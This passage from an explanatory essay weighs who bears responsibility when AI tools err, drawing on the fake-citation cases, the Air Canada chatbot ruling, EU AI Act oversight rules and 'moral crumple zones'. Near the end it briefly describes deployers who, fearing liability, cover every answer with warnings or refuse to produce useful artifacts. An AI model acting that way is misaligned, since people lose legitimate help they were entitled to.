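Courts have generally held lawyers responsible for what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself, but that the rules require lawyers to ensure their filings are accurate. He imposed a fine after finding that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court warned that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings. It also extended responsibility beyond the person who signed, telling heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent such citations.

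*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, by contrast, held the company responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

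The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But its result is compatible with the lawyers' cases. A lawyer owes the court a duty to check and usually has the means to do it, whereas Moffatt owed Air Canada no such duty, and the company controlled both the chatbot and the page that contradicted it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. The evidence on training suggests that awareness gives only modest protection. Many agents that draft emails or suggest commands are also not high-risk systems under the Act. The article covers oversight before any harm occurs and doesn't settle who pays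 for a loss.

Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* describes a risk in such arrangements. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. Meta's remark that its incident would not have happened if the engineer had "known better" has this effect, whether or not Meta intended it.

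**One reason to hold the person responsible** is that they often know things that the deployer, the organisation that provides the agent, does not. For example, the clerk may be the only one who knows that the supplier never changes banks. The person also makes the last decision, and someone who bears none of the loss has less reason to check. Clients and courts rely on professional signatures, which would mean little if "the agent wrote it" were a defence. But holding people responsible doesn't give them information that the screen left out, and the phishing results suggest that people find it hard to stay attentive even when they know about the danger.

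The case for holding the deployer responsible is that it chooses the sources, the display and the warnings, and sees failures across all its users. It can protect all of them with one change to a copy button, whereas users would each have to find the problem themselves. Liability would also give the deployer a reason to run the tests described above. The main objection is that a deployer worried about lawsuits may cover every answer with warnings, which people would soon ignore, or refuse to produce useful artifacts. Courts could discourage this by giving little weight to general disclaimers.

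The fairest division of responsibility depends on whether the person had a real chance to catch the problem. If the deployer's own test showed that 30 per cent of users made the false payment, the deployer can hardly call the next user who makes it careless. It has a much better case for blaming the clerk if the records show that the clerk saw a flag about the changed account number, had time to phone the supplier and paid anyway. If the employer set a deadline that left no time for the call, much of the responsibility belongs to the employer.
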